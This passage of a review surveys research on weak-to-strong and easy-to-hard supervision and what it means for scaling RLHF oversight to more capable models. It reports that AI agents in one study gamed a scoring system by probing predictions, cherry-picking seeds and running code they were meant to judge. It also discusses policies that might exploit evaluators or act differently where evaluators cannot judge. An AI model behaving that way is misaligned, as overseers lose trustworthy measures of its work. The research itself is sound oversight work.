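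*EnsemW2S* (2025) shows why results from different pairs of models are hard to combine. PGR exceeded 100% on science questions when the second-smallest GPT-2 model supervised the next one up. The study also pooled several weak models to get more accurate labels, but these brought no improvement when the smallest GPT-2 supervised the largest models. If that result is typical, it counts against the verification reading, which predicts that PGR tracks label accuracy whatever the supervisor's size. The study concluded that capability measures the gap between two models better than size does.

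More training can also shrink a student's advantage over its supervisor. In *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), students became more accurate as their supervisors did, but with more training they drifted back toward the supervisor's accuracy. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a larger student beat its teacher only when training data was limited, and matched the teacher when there was enough data.

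### More experiments on preferences

Since 2025, several groups have returned to human preferences, the task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on six public datasets about helpful or harmless replies. Jeon and colleagues trained the policy itself with DPO on pairs that a weak model had ranked, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The table gives their results for plain training on weak labels.

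| Study | Supervisor and student | What the student learned | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | GPT-4 family, many different gaps | To predict which reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% |
| Jeon and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 7 billion parameters | To write replies | 22%, 23% and 41% |
| Le and colleagues | Llama 3, 1 and 8 billion parameters | To predict which reply the labels prefer | 32% to 146% |
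| Le and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters | To predict which reply the labels prefer | −89% to about 1,000% |

The extreme values in the last row come from dividing by a very small gap. On one dataset, the Qwen supervisor and the ceiling were less than a tenth of a point apart, so a gain of 0.8 points produced a PGR of about 1,000%. The gaps for the Llama models were larger, but still only 2 to 5 points, and accuracy often varied by more than half a point between repeated runs. These results mostly show that an eight-billion-parameter model is barely better at this task than a much smaller one, not that weak supervision now works well for preferences. Meta had also tuned these Llama models as assistants, so the student had probably already learned a good deal about human preferences.

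Accuracy is easier to interpret here than PGR. Averaged over both model families, plain students scored only 1.0 point below the ceiling on the kind of data they had trained on. When Le and colleagues tested the students on other preference datasets, they scored 6.4 points below a reward model trained on correct labels from the new dataset. Weak labels accounted for only 1.15 of those points. Students trained on correct labels from the original dataset also fell short by the other 5.2, so changing the dataset lowered accuracy far more than using weak labels did.

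Unfamiliar data can also make the labels worse. When Jeon and colleagues had an image model label pictures distorted in 19 ways it had not seen in training, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of them. Human evaluators could face the same problem if a more capable model's answers look unlike anything they have judged before. In the preference experiments, however, PGR was nearly the same whether the supervisor judging harmlessness had been trained on helpfulness (22%) or on harmlessness (23%). The student of the helpfulness-trained supervisor had three times as much data, which may have masked the effect of worse labels.

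Other researchers have the weak model write whole answers for the strong one to learn from. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), models with 3 billion parameters wrote answers for models with 7 or 8 billion. The method favors words that became more likely during the small model's own preference training, as measured by the same log-ratio that turns a policy into a reward model. On two tests of instruction following, the strong models improved by an average of about 16.5% over their scores before this training. Because this compares the strong models with their own starting point, it is more direct evidence of improvement than a positive PGR.

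### Claude agents look for better methods

In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways to use weak labels. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The task was again to predict preferences between chat replies, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

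Several of the agents' methods relied heavily on what the strong model had already learned. One, with a PGR of 0.78, used several differently worded prompts to ask the untrained student which reply was better. It estimated when the supervisor's labels were likely to be wrong, combined the labels with the student's answers and trained on the result. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's activations for a pattern that gave consistent answers when the two replies swapped places. It used the weak labels to decide which end of the pattern meant "better" and trained mainly on examples where the pattern and the labels agreed.

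The gains only partly carried over to new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking math answers and 0.47 on checking code, where people had achieved about half that. The second method reached 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method depended on the student's initial judgments, which were much weaker for code.

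Wen and colleagues also took the method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved accuracy by half a point, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they failed to draw those preferences out, because they asked the model only for a one-word choice with no reasoning first. This was a single trial of one method, so it doesn't rule out success at that scale.

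The 0.97 should be read with caution because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which gave them indirect access to the correct labels. Some exploited this. One trick was to change a single prediction and see whether the score went up. Others were to retrain with many random seeds and keep the highest-scoring model, or to run the code they were supposed to judge. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, and the results on new tasks are evidence that at least one method did more than exploit the scoring. But even agents that didn't cheat used scores based on the correct labels to decide which methods to keep. People supervising a model beyond their own ability would have no such scores.

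### What the results mean for the evaluator's advantage

In most of these experiments, the student became more accurate than the model that supplied its labels. An evaluator therefore does not have to be better at a task than the model it helps train, which rules out the strictest form of the capability reading.

The supervisor did often have one advantage over the student, because it had already learned the task from correct labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that starts at 60% accuracy, learns from a smaller teacher at 70% and finishes at 75%. The future problem for RLHF, by contrast, is a model that is already better at the task than its evaluators before they give any feedback. The chess students that got worse were probably in this position, since they had started out better than their supervisors. Their decline suggests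 that labels from a weaker evaluator can reduce a model's ability as well as bring it out.

The language results fit the explanation that pretraining supplies the concepts. Burns and colleagues found that prompting the largest models with five correctly labeled examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning them on correct labels, so the models needed little instruction. Similar questions had probably appeared in their pretraining data. But familiarity is not enough, since the pretraining data also included many chess games and larger students still recovered less of the gap on chess puzzles.

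Burns and colleagues concluded from the weak preference results that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. The warning is reasonable, but a PGR of 10% does not mean that RLHF would fail. A reward model only slightly better than its weak supervisor could still be accurate enough to improve a policy. It could also score ordinary replies accurately but give high scores to bad replies that a policy would learn to write.

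Burns and colleagues could not tell which would happen because they ran no reinforcement learning. Le and colleagues ran only a mild test, in which student reward models chose the best of four existing replies. Students penalized for drifting from their pretrained representations chose correctly 2.2 percentage points more often than plain students.

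## Why does the student beat its teacher, and would it with human feedback?

Training on a weak model's labels rewards the student for reproducing their mistakes as well as their correct answers. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero. Yet PGR is usually positive, so something keeps the student from copying every mistake. Theorists have proposed many mechanisms since 2023. In most of them, the student either averages out mistakes it cannot fit or falls back on concepts it learned in pretraining. How well either mechanism works depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes, and human raters may make a different kind from small models.

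### An example with two essays

Suppose two essays both deserve 6 out of 10, but the supervisor gives the first a 5 and the second an 8. If the student detects no difference between the essays that could explain the gap, it has to give both the same score, and the score that best fits the labels is their average, 6.5. The supervisor's mean squared error is (1² + 2²) / 2 = 2.5. The student's is 0.5² = 0.25, a tenth as large, even though it was trained only on incorrect scores.

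Now suppose the second essay is longer, and the supervisor always gives longer essays more points. A student that can measure length could reproduce both scores exactly, and it would then do no better than the supervisor. But it may not learn to reward length. Pretraining on human writing has probably given it a concept close to "good essay", and matching that concept to the labels takes only a small change to the model. Adding a bonus for length takes a further change, so if training ends early enough, the student scores essays mainly by quality. A student without pretraining has no such concept and must build one from labels that mix quality with length.

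### When disagreement means improvement

In the first version of the example, the student's mean squared disagreement with its supervisor is 1.5² = 2.25, exactly the amount by which the error fell. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − student's disagreement with the supervisor

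All three quantities are mean squared differences, which the proof treats as squared distances between points. Each way of scoring the essays is a point, and the ones the student can learn form a region. Training moves the student to the point in that region nearest to the supervisor. If the region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the correct scores lie inside it, then the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the correct scores meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

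The region is convex if researchers train only the last linear layer of a network, but usually not if they train all of it. The assumption that the student can represent the correct scores matters even more. Suppose the essays really deserved 4 and 8. The supervisor's scores of 5 and 8 would have an error of only 0.5. A student that gave both essays 6.5 would still disagree with the supervisor by 2.25, but its error would be 4.25. The theorem also assumes that the student finds the best possible fit to the labels across all the data. Charikar and colleagues relax these last two assumptions in a second theorem, which adds error terms. Those terms disappear only as the student's best possible answers approach the correct ones and the number of labels grows.

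In experiments on synthetic and real data, the student's gain over its teacher closely matched the disagreement between them. This is attractive for oversight because measuring disagreement doesn't require gold labels. For RLHF, though, someone would first have to know that the reward model can represent what people really want. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any disagreement, because a student that can fit all of its teacher's mistakes may not disagree with it at all.

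### Mistakes that are costly to copy

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked when a student will fail to fit its teacher's mistakes in classification. Their answer is that copying a mistake has to cost the student accuracy elsewhere. Suppose the supervisor mislabels one movie review but correctly labels many paraphrases of it. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer can match the wrong label only by getting the paraphrases wrong too, and training penalizes that. For each class of examples, they proved a bound of this form:

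true error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2) + a penalty for unstable answers

Here α is the share of wrong labels, and c measures how closely paraphrases connect the correctly labeled examples to the wrongly labeled ones. If c is 0.8, a group containing half of the correctly labeled examples has paraphrases among at least 40% of the wrongly labeled ones. The penalty grows with the share of examples on which the student changes its answer when the wording changes. If c is 0, the bound guarantees only that the student's error cannot exceed its disagreement with the labels plus the labels' error rate. A larger c lowers the bound, in some cases below α, which means the student must be more accurate than its supervisor.

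The experiment's supervisor was a crude rule that called a movie review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model's representation of the review. On negative reviews that contained these words, the supervisor was wrong 11% of the time and the student only 4%, even in the worst of five training runs. On positive reviews, the supervisor was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. An average over both classes would hide this difference. The student also classified reviews that the supervisor could not label, with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones.

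This result depends on the student's own representation. A student that only counts words can fit every label by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and learn nothing more. Lang and colleagues use this example to show that the same labels can produce a large gain in one student and none in another.

### What pretraining adds

Averaging can remove scattered errors but cannot supply knowledge the supervisor lacks. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) proves this for simple networks with random, untrained features. A student that stops training at the right time can greatly improve on its supervisor if the supervisor can represent every part of the correct answer, but if the supervisor cannot represent one part, no choice of stopping time reduces the error by more than a constant factor.

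Pretraining can remove this limit. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in a simple nonlinear model that a student can learn a task's easy features from its teacher and use its own pretraining for harder features that the teacher cannot capture. In the essay example, the student would learn from the labels that the scores are about quality, and its pretraining would let it judge quality more finely than the supervisor can.

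*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls pretraining essential for language models. In their theory, a student that starts close enough to the correct solution moves toward it even with imperfect labels, until the supervisor's bias stops its progress. On a hard enough task, a student that starts from a random point learns almost nothing from the same amount of data, even if every label is correct.

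To test this, Yao and colleagues took 154 snapshots of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and 317 of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, saved at successive points in pretraining. On each snapshot they trained a linear layer to predict which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a supervisor model with about one billion parameters. Students built on roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots did not beat their supervisor. Performance rose gradually across later snapshots, then leveled off. They call this a phase transition, but "gradual improvement" describes their results better.

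The experiment does not isolate the effect of pretraining as cleanly as the theory does. An early snapshot is a poor language model, so it may do worse than a fixed supervisor just because it isn't yet stronger. Yao and colleagues also found that a linear classifier's accuracy on a snapshot predicted the student's later success very well, with an R² of about 0.90 in one case. But the student was also a linear classifier on a frozen network, so the two measurements were bound to be close.

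### Noise reduction alone gives a positive PGR

The student also beats its teacher in much simpler models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in networks with no pretraining, where the student's only advantage is its size. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)* (Geng, Hansen and Li, 2026) shows it in ordinary logistic regression even when the student has no more capacity than its teacher.

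That result relies on stopping the student's training early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) removes this advantage as well. Its supervisor and student are the same kind of linear model, each with p adjustable weights, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The supervisor learns from noisy data and then labels m new examples for the student. If m is at least p, the labels determine every weight, so the student becomes an exact copy of the supervisor. If m is smaller than p, the student recovers only part of the supervisor's weights and loses some useful signal and some noise.

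Whether this helps depends on the data. The student learns most about the directions in which the data vary most. If most of the useful signal lies in those directions, the student can lose more noise than signal and beat its supervisor, but this can't happen if the data vary equally in every direction. More labels can also remove the advantage. A student with 1,000 weights might do better than its supervisor after 600 labels, but after 1,000 it would be identical to the supervisor.

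Language models show a similar pattern. "Distillation Scaling Laws" found that larger students beat their teachers only when data was limited. In Burns and colleagues' preference experiments, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse well before they had seen every label once. They were learning to predict how the supervisor errs, not memorizing individual labels, since they had seen each one at most once. Stopping training at the best point, which can only be found with gold labels, would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on preferences and 15 on language tasks.

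These results limit what we can conclude about RLHF from a positive PGR. A linear model has no concept of a helpful reply, yet it can beat its supervisor by filtering out noise. The same filtering could explain a modest positive PGR on preference data, even if the student's concept of what people want is no better than its supervisor's.

Researchers can learn more from the size of the gain if they compare it with the gain from noise reduction alone. One suitable control is to train a fresh copy of the supervisor on the supervisor's own labels. The copy has the same pretraining and capacity, so any gain would come from the refitting. Only the strong student's gain beyond the copy's would suggest that the student has better concepts.

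### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues tested how much the type of mistake matters by changing it while keeping the labels equally accurate. They gave the student all the features from one model's internal representation of science questions, but gave each supervisor only some of them. The student could therefore represent anything the supervisor had learned, including its mistakes, and it did not improve substantially on the supervisor. They then trained a student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, and this student was much more accurate than its labels.

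A third version of the experiment added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as this supervisor had been before the flips. It removed the random errors but not the systematic ones, which is the most direct evidence that the two kinds of error affect the student differently.

The pattern also appeared when Burns and colleagues trained full language models. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, students learned those mistakes much faster than they learned a weak model's ordinary errors. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. The results varied widely between types of mistake even though the labels were equally accurate, which is a problem for the verification reading's prediction that PGR simply follows label accuracy.

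The most extreme test added a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. Plain training had a PGR of about 0.2 on the original questions and 0.002 on the altered ones. With the confidence loss, PGR had reached about 0.8 but averaged only 0.046 on the altered questions, though the loss still helped on several tasks. A model that can accurately predict a rater's verdict is in almost the same position as one that is given it, even though real questions don't include the verdict.

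### When the student sees different data

Mistakes can also become harder to correct when the supervisor learned from a different mix of examples than it later labels. For instance, an image model may recognize cows partly by the grass around them, which works for most photographs but fails for the minority of cows standing on sand. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analyzed such cases mathematically and found that the student always beats its supervisor, given enough labels, if the minority makes up the same share of both models' training data. If the shares differ, the student may not beat its supervisor even with unlimited labels.

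The gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the shares. The squared difference is 0.01 when the minority goes from 10% to 20%, and 0.16 when it goes from 10% to 50%. Experiments on several image benchmarks supported the theory. Liu and colleagues partly remedied the problem by retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident, which consistently helped across ten pairs of models.

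Human raters rely on similar shortcuts. A rater might treat careful formatting as a sign of a careful answer, which works as long as the two usually go together. RLHF changes the mix of answers as the policy learns, so a shortcut that was reliable when raters gave their labels may later fail.

### Why future models may be harder to supervise

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models, both of which could make their results too optimistic. The first, which they call imitation saliency, is that future models could copy human mistakes more easily than these students copied a small model's mistakes.

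The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. They often agreed with the supervisor on a larger share of questions than the supervisor got right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must give the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 10%. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. That is encouraging, but the trend could reverse with human raters, because a larger model has also learned more about people.

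In the essay example, a future model might already represent two concepts, "what this essay deserves" and "what this rater would give it". Only the second concept fits the scores of 5 and 8 exactly.

The other disanalogy is pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining data probably included similar questions with human answers, but a superhuman model may know things that no person has written down, perhaps because it learned them through reinforcement learning. Weak labels may be worse at drawing out such knowledge.

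Burns and colleagues tested part of this with image models. They used AlexNet, an older network that classified 56.6% of their test photographs correctly, to supervise two models pretrained on images without labels. The stronger one reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. The other had a PGR of about 58%. A student can therefore beat its supervisor even if its pretraining included no examples of the task's answers. But people can recognize the objects in these photographs, so the experiment does not test knowledge beyond human ability.

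### Human mistakes and small models' mistakes

A strong student may fail to correct its supervisor's mistake because it makes the same one, or because it can predict the mistake and learns to copy it. Shared mistakes are common when models supervise models. "Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" (2025) found that students gained more from supervisors whose knowledge complemented their own, and that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. In theoretical work, Liu and colleagues also show that the gain is larger when the supervisor and the student represent the task differently. Experiments with more capable supervisors could therefore show smaller gains because the two models make more of the same mistakes, a reason that does not apply to human supervisors.

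Human raters make many mistakes for reasons that models don't share, such as tiredness or lack of time. This favors human feedback, but human mistakes are probably easier for a language model to predict. It is unclear which effect is larger, and experiments with model supervisors cannot settle it.

Agreement between raters gives some idea of how much human error is random. InstructGPT's raters agreed 70 to 80% of the time. If two raters make mistakes independently and each is right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 75% would then mean that each rater is right about 85% of the time, and a reward model could average out most of their errors. However, the calculation doesn't account for mistakes that raters share. If they all prefer flattering answers, they will agree more often, and the calculation will overestimate their accuracy.

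The weak-to-strong results are therefore good evidence about scattered human errors, but much weaker evidence about errors that people share, which are also the ones a policy could learn to exploit. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct test: having third graders supervise the strongest available models. Researchers could check whether the student models correct mistakes that most of the children make, and whether larger student models copy those mistakes less, as they did when small models supervised them, or more.

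## Does supervision on easy tasks carry over to hard ones?

A weak supervisor labels every task and gets some of them wrong. People could instead label only the tasks they can judge reliably. The labels would then be correct, but the model would get no feedback on hard tasks and would have to apply what it learned from easy ones. Researchers call this "easy-to-hard generalization" when it succeeds.

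Even when the labels on easy tasks contain no mistakes for the student to copy, it can still learn a rule that fits those tasks and fails on hard ones. For example, the true answer to an easy question is usually also the answer people expect, so a student trained on correct labels could learn to give either one. The two rules lead to different answers only on questions that people often get wrong, and those questions have no labels.

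### Ten easy examples

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, ran most of their tests on Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. In the main experiments they showed it eight or ten questions with correct answers and then gave it a hard test. They compared easy examples with hard examples and with no examples at all, using a measure called the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

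SGR = (score with easy examples − score with none) / (score with hard examples − score with none)

If the model scores 50% on the hard test with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the SGR is 80%. Unlike PGR, SGR uses the model's score with no examples as the baseline, so a positive value means the easy examples helped.

Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in seven ways. Six reflect what people find hard: school grade, expert ratings, the type of thinking a question requires, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of the question and the answer. The seventh is how poorly smaller language models predict the correct answer. Questions that were hard by one measure were often not hard by another, but the model generally did worse on the harder questions under each measure.

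The SGR was above 70% on all four datasets, but only one of the estimates is precise. It was 96% (with a 95% margin of error of ±10 points) when examples from grades 3 to 5 prepared the model for grade 8 science, and 97% (±59) when high-school examples prepared it for college science and math. It was 79% (±60) for math word problems with many steps and 72% (±93) for trivia that requires combining several facts, so the trivia result is compatible with no carry-over at all.

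Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, as the pretraining explanation predicts. Ten examples are too few to teach a model college physics. On word problems of all difficulties, eight worked examples raised accuracy from 5% to 56%, and it is implausible that the model learned arithmetic from them. The model also didn't just learn the answer format, because trivial questions in the same format produced different scores. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

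Carry-over weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. On the college questions, the SGR was 74% with grade 8 examples and 57% with grade 3 examples. The SGR did not change much between models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

### An evaluator trained on easy problems

Those experiments had no evaluator to judge the model's answers to hard problems. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) added one in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. Their models were the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open model specialized in mathematics.

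The generator, the model that writes solutions, was first trained without an evaluator. On the whole test, including easy problems, the 7B generator scored 30.0% after learning from easy problems in MetaMath, a set of solutions written by ChatGPT, and 31.4% after learning from problems of all levels. The 34B generator scored 32.2% and 35.4%. On the hard problems alone (levels 4 and 5), the 7B generator scored 14.9% after easy training, 13.7% after training on all levels and 15.3% after hard training. The test has about 260 hard problems, so the best and worst of these three scores differ by only about four problems. Easy training did about as well as hard training here, but both left the generator solving only about 15% of the hard problems.

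Sun and colleagues then trained reward models on the easy problems. The main type estimates whether each step of a solution is correct, so it can score solutions to hard problems without being given the answers. They used these reward models in two ways.

The first use of the reward model was to choose among many solutions to the same problem. Weighted voting adds up the reward model's scores for all the solutions that reach the same final answer, then picks the answer with the highest total. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34B generator reached 52.5%. Much of that came from voting alone, since an unweighted majority vote among 256 solutions already reached 43% to 46%, depending on the training data. The reward model and the extra solutions together added six to nine points.

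Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting beat majority voting by more on hard problems than on easy ones, and concluded that evaluators carry over to hard tasks better than generators do. The verification reading predicts this. But a majority vote is already right on many easy problems, so an evaluator has less room to improve on it there.

They also had a 7B evaluator rank the 34B generator's solutions, and this still improved the results. This is the study's most direct test of a smaller evaluator, but the capability gap was modest. Although the generator was about five times larger, the 7B model scored 19.8% and the 34B model 24.8% when each gave a single answer after training on the easy problems in the data used for ranking. Weighted voting also relies partly on the generator, because an answer it produces often can win with mediocre scores. Picking the single highest-scoring solution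 relies on the evaluator alone, and this generally worked less well, which Sun and colleagues suspect was due to overoptimization.

### Reinforcement learning with the easy-trained evaluator

The second use was as a reward in reinforcement learning. The table gives results for the 7B model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting model scored 28.8% in this comparison rather than 30.0%.

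| Training of the 7B model | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy solutions only, no reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Then PPO on easy problems, rewarded for correct final answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Then PPO on all problems, rewarded by the easy-trained reward model and for correct answers to easy problems | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Then PPO on all problems, rewarded for correct final answers | 50.8% | 13.4% | 31.2% |

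The 34.0% score slightly beat the previous best reinforcement learning result in this setting, 33.0%, which came from a model trained on all levels. But almost all of the gain over the starting model was on easy problems. The number of hard problems solved rose from about 39 to about 42.

In the same table, the model trained with rewards from the easy-trained reward model solved about seven more hard problems than the model rewarded for correct answers to those problems. With a different training set, the difference was about eleven. One likely reason is that the reward model scores every step, while checking the final answer gives only one score for the whole solution. An evaluator that has never seen a correct answer to a hard problem can therefore still be useful for training a model to solve hard problems.

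Two features of the design limit what these runs show about RLHF. The reward model was the same size as the policy, so the runs do not test a weaker evaluator. Sun and colleagues also decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 other problems from all five levels, which requires correct answers to the hard ones. If the policy had begun to exploit the evaluator, this check would have ended the run before much damage showed in the results. People supervising a model on problems they cannot solve could not run this check.

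The models in both studies were also weak by current standards. The best models now solve nearly all of MATH, so levels 4 and 5 are no longer hard for them. This doesn't invalidate the results, but repeating the experiment with a current policy would require much harder problems.

### Chess puzzles and ten levels of difficulty

Burns and colleagues had already found a case where easy supervision failed. In an appendix to "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (2023), they trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions and tested them on hard ones. Each puzzle has an Elo rating based on how often human players solve it. The maximum rating in the easy sets varied from 800 to 1300, and the hard puzzles were rated at least 2000.

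Training on easy puzzles improved average play, and the benefit extended somewhat beyond the training range, often to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on the hard puzzles, the models did about as well as the same models without this training, or slightly worse. One possible reason is that the obvious capture is often right in easy puzzles and wrong in hard ones, so a model that learns to prefer it gets better at easy puzzles and worse at hard ones.

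The same appendix has more encouraging results for language tasks. Large models often did well after training only on questions that small models could answer, though training on harder questions generally led to higher accuracy. The labels were all correct and the number of examples was the same, so the difference in accuracy came from difficulty alone.

These experiments all date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones are also mixed. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, defined difficulty by the results of thousands of language models on six public datasets. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β:

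P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

This is the same curve that turns two reward scores into a preference, with the model's ability and the question's difficulty in place of the scores. Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty (β), trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, and tested them on the others.

Training on one group of tasks helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and eventually the trained models did worse than before training. On a broad test of academic knowledge, models trained on the easiest group improved on neighboring groups but did poorly on the harder half. Kordi et al. say this directly challenges the claims of Hase et al. and Sun et al.

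It challenges the first more than the second. Kordi and colleagues trained only generators, so we can't tell from their results whether an evaluator would have carried over better to hard tasks. Their models had also been through instruction training, which had probably already brought out much of what easy examples could bring out of Llama 2. Some of the questions that thousands of models get wrong may have errors in the answer key, and no training would help with those.

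Whether gains carry over also depends on the training method. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on short planning problems improved results on longer ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used. Gains from reinforcement learning carried over best. But *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared models trained on five levels of difficulty and found that those trained on easier problems did not improve on harder ones. Models trained on the two hardest levels also did well on easy problems.

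Reinforcement learning can struggle with hard problems even when the rewards are correct. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), it clearly improved performance only on the easier groups of problems, even when training focused on the harder ones. Sun and colleagues' small gains on levels 4 and 5 are weak evidence against their evaluator, since a perfect evaluator might not have produced much larger gains.

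### Imperfect feedback on hard tasks

Labeling hard tasks is sometimes better than leaving them unlabeled. In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model either on full solutions to hard math problems or on solutions to easier parts of the same problems. The full solutions were more useful even when 90% of them reached the wrong answer and all the solutions to the easier parts were correct.

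Hase and colleagues had found the opposite on college multiple-choice questions, where training on easy questions with 10% of labels wrong worked better than training on hard questions with 20% wrong. The findings probably differ because a wrong choice among four options teaches nothing useful, while a long solution can be mostly sound and still end in the wrong number. Results from He and colleagues support this. Two teacher models both got about 90% of the answers wrong, but students of the one with more faulty steps scored 12 points lower on MATH than students of the other, and lower than students trained on the easier parts.

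Human evaluators in RLHF usually give a verdict, which is closer to a multiple-choice label than to a worked solution. This strengthens the case for having them judge only what they understand.

### Hard for people and hard for models

These studies disagree partly because they define "hard" differently. Kordi and colleagues found little relation between their difficulty scores and most human measures of difficulty. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between their scores and answer length on MATH. The correlation between their scores and the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on grade-school problems and −0.08 on MATH.

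On other tasks, human and model difficulty agree modestly. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between human difficulty and the models' misses on the New York Times Spelling Bee, using data from about 10,000 human solvers per puzzle. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested models on deliberately confusing code and reports average correlations of about 0.24 to 0.30 for reasoning models and no significant correlation for the others.

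How hard a problem is for people determines whether they can label it correctly, while how hard it is for the model determines whether the model needs the label. If the two are only loosely related, a set of problems that people find hard will contain many that the model can already solve, and supervision on easy problems will seem to carry over well. Hase and colleagues mostly sorted questions by human difficulty and found strong carry-over, while Kordi and colleagues sorted by model difficulty and found little. The chess results from Burns and colleagues don't fit this pattern, because they used human ratings and still saw no benefit on the hardest puzzles.

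Models have information about how difficult problems are for humans, even if their own mistakes follow a different pattern. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained simple linear classifiers on the internal activations of 60 models. On problems from a mathematics competition, the classifiers could predict human difficulty with a correlation of about 0.88, but were much worse at predicting difficulty for models. A policy could in principle use this information to behave differently on problems its evaluators cannot judge. The study gives no evidence that models do this, but training on correct labels for easy problems would not penalize it.

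### When several rules fit the easy labels

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether an evaluator trained on easy tasks learns to detect truth or something that usually accompanies it. They trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations, using labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then applied it to harder material and compared it with methods that use no labels.

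The results were poor when another feature stood out more than truth. The easy-trained classifier and nearly all the other methods were tested on whether they could identify which of politicians' statements were factually correct, and their outputs tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. On math problems, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt described a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Adding punctuation or changing the tense did much less harm.

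The easy-trained classifier did well on one test that matters for safety, scoring harmless sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. Although it had learned only from comparing numbers, it ranked 87% of such pairs correctly with a 70-billion-parameter model and 67% with an 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing gives 50%. The methods without labels ranked at most 75% correctly with either model when at least 99% of their training examples were harmless.

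An evaluator trained on easy tasks can therefore judge very different ones, but its success depends on which concepts are prominent in the underlying model. This is a problem for RLHF because approval is a prominent concept too. Canavan and colleagues did not train a policy against their classifiers. If they had, agreeing with the user would have been an obvious way for the policy to raise its score.

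### Separating the evaluator's lead from the policy's knowledge

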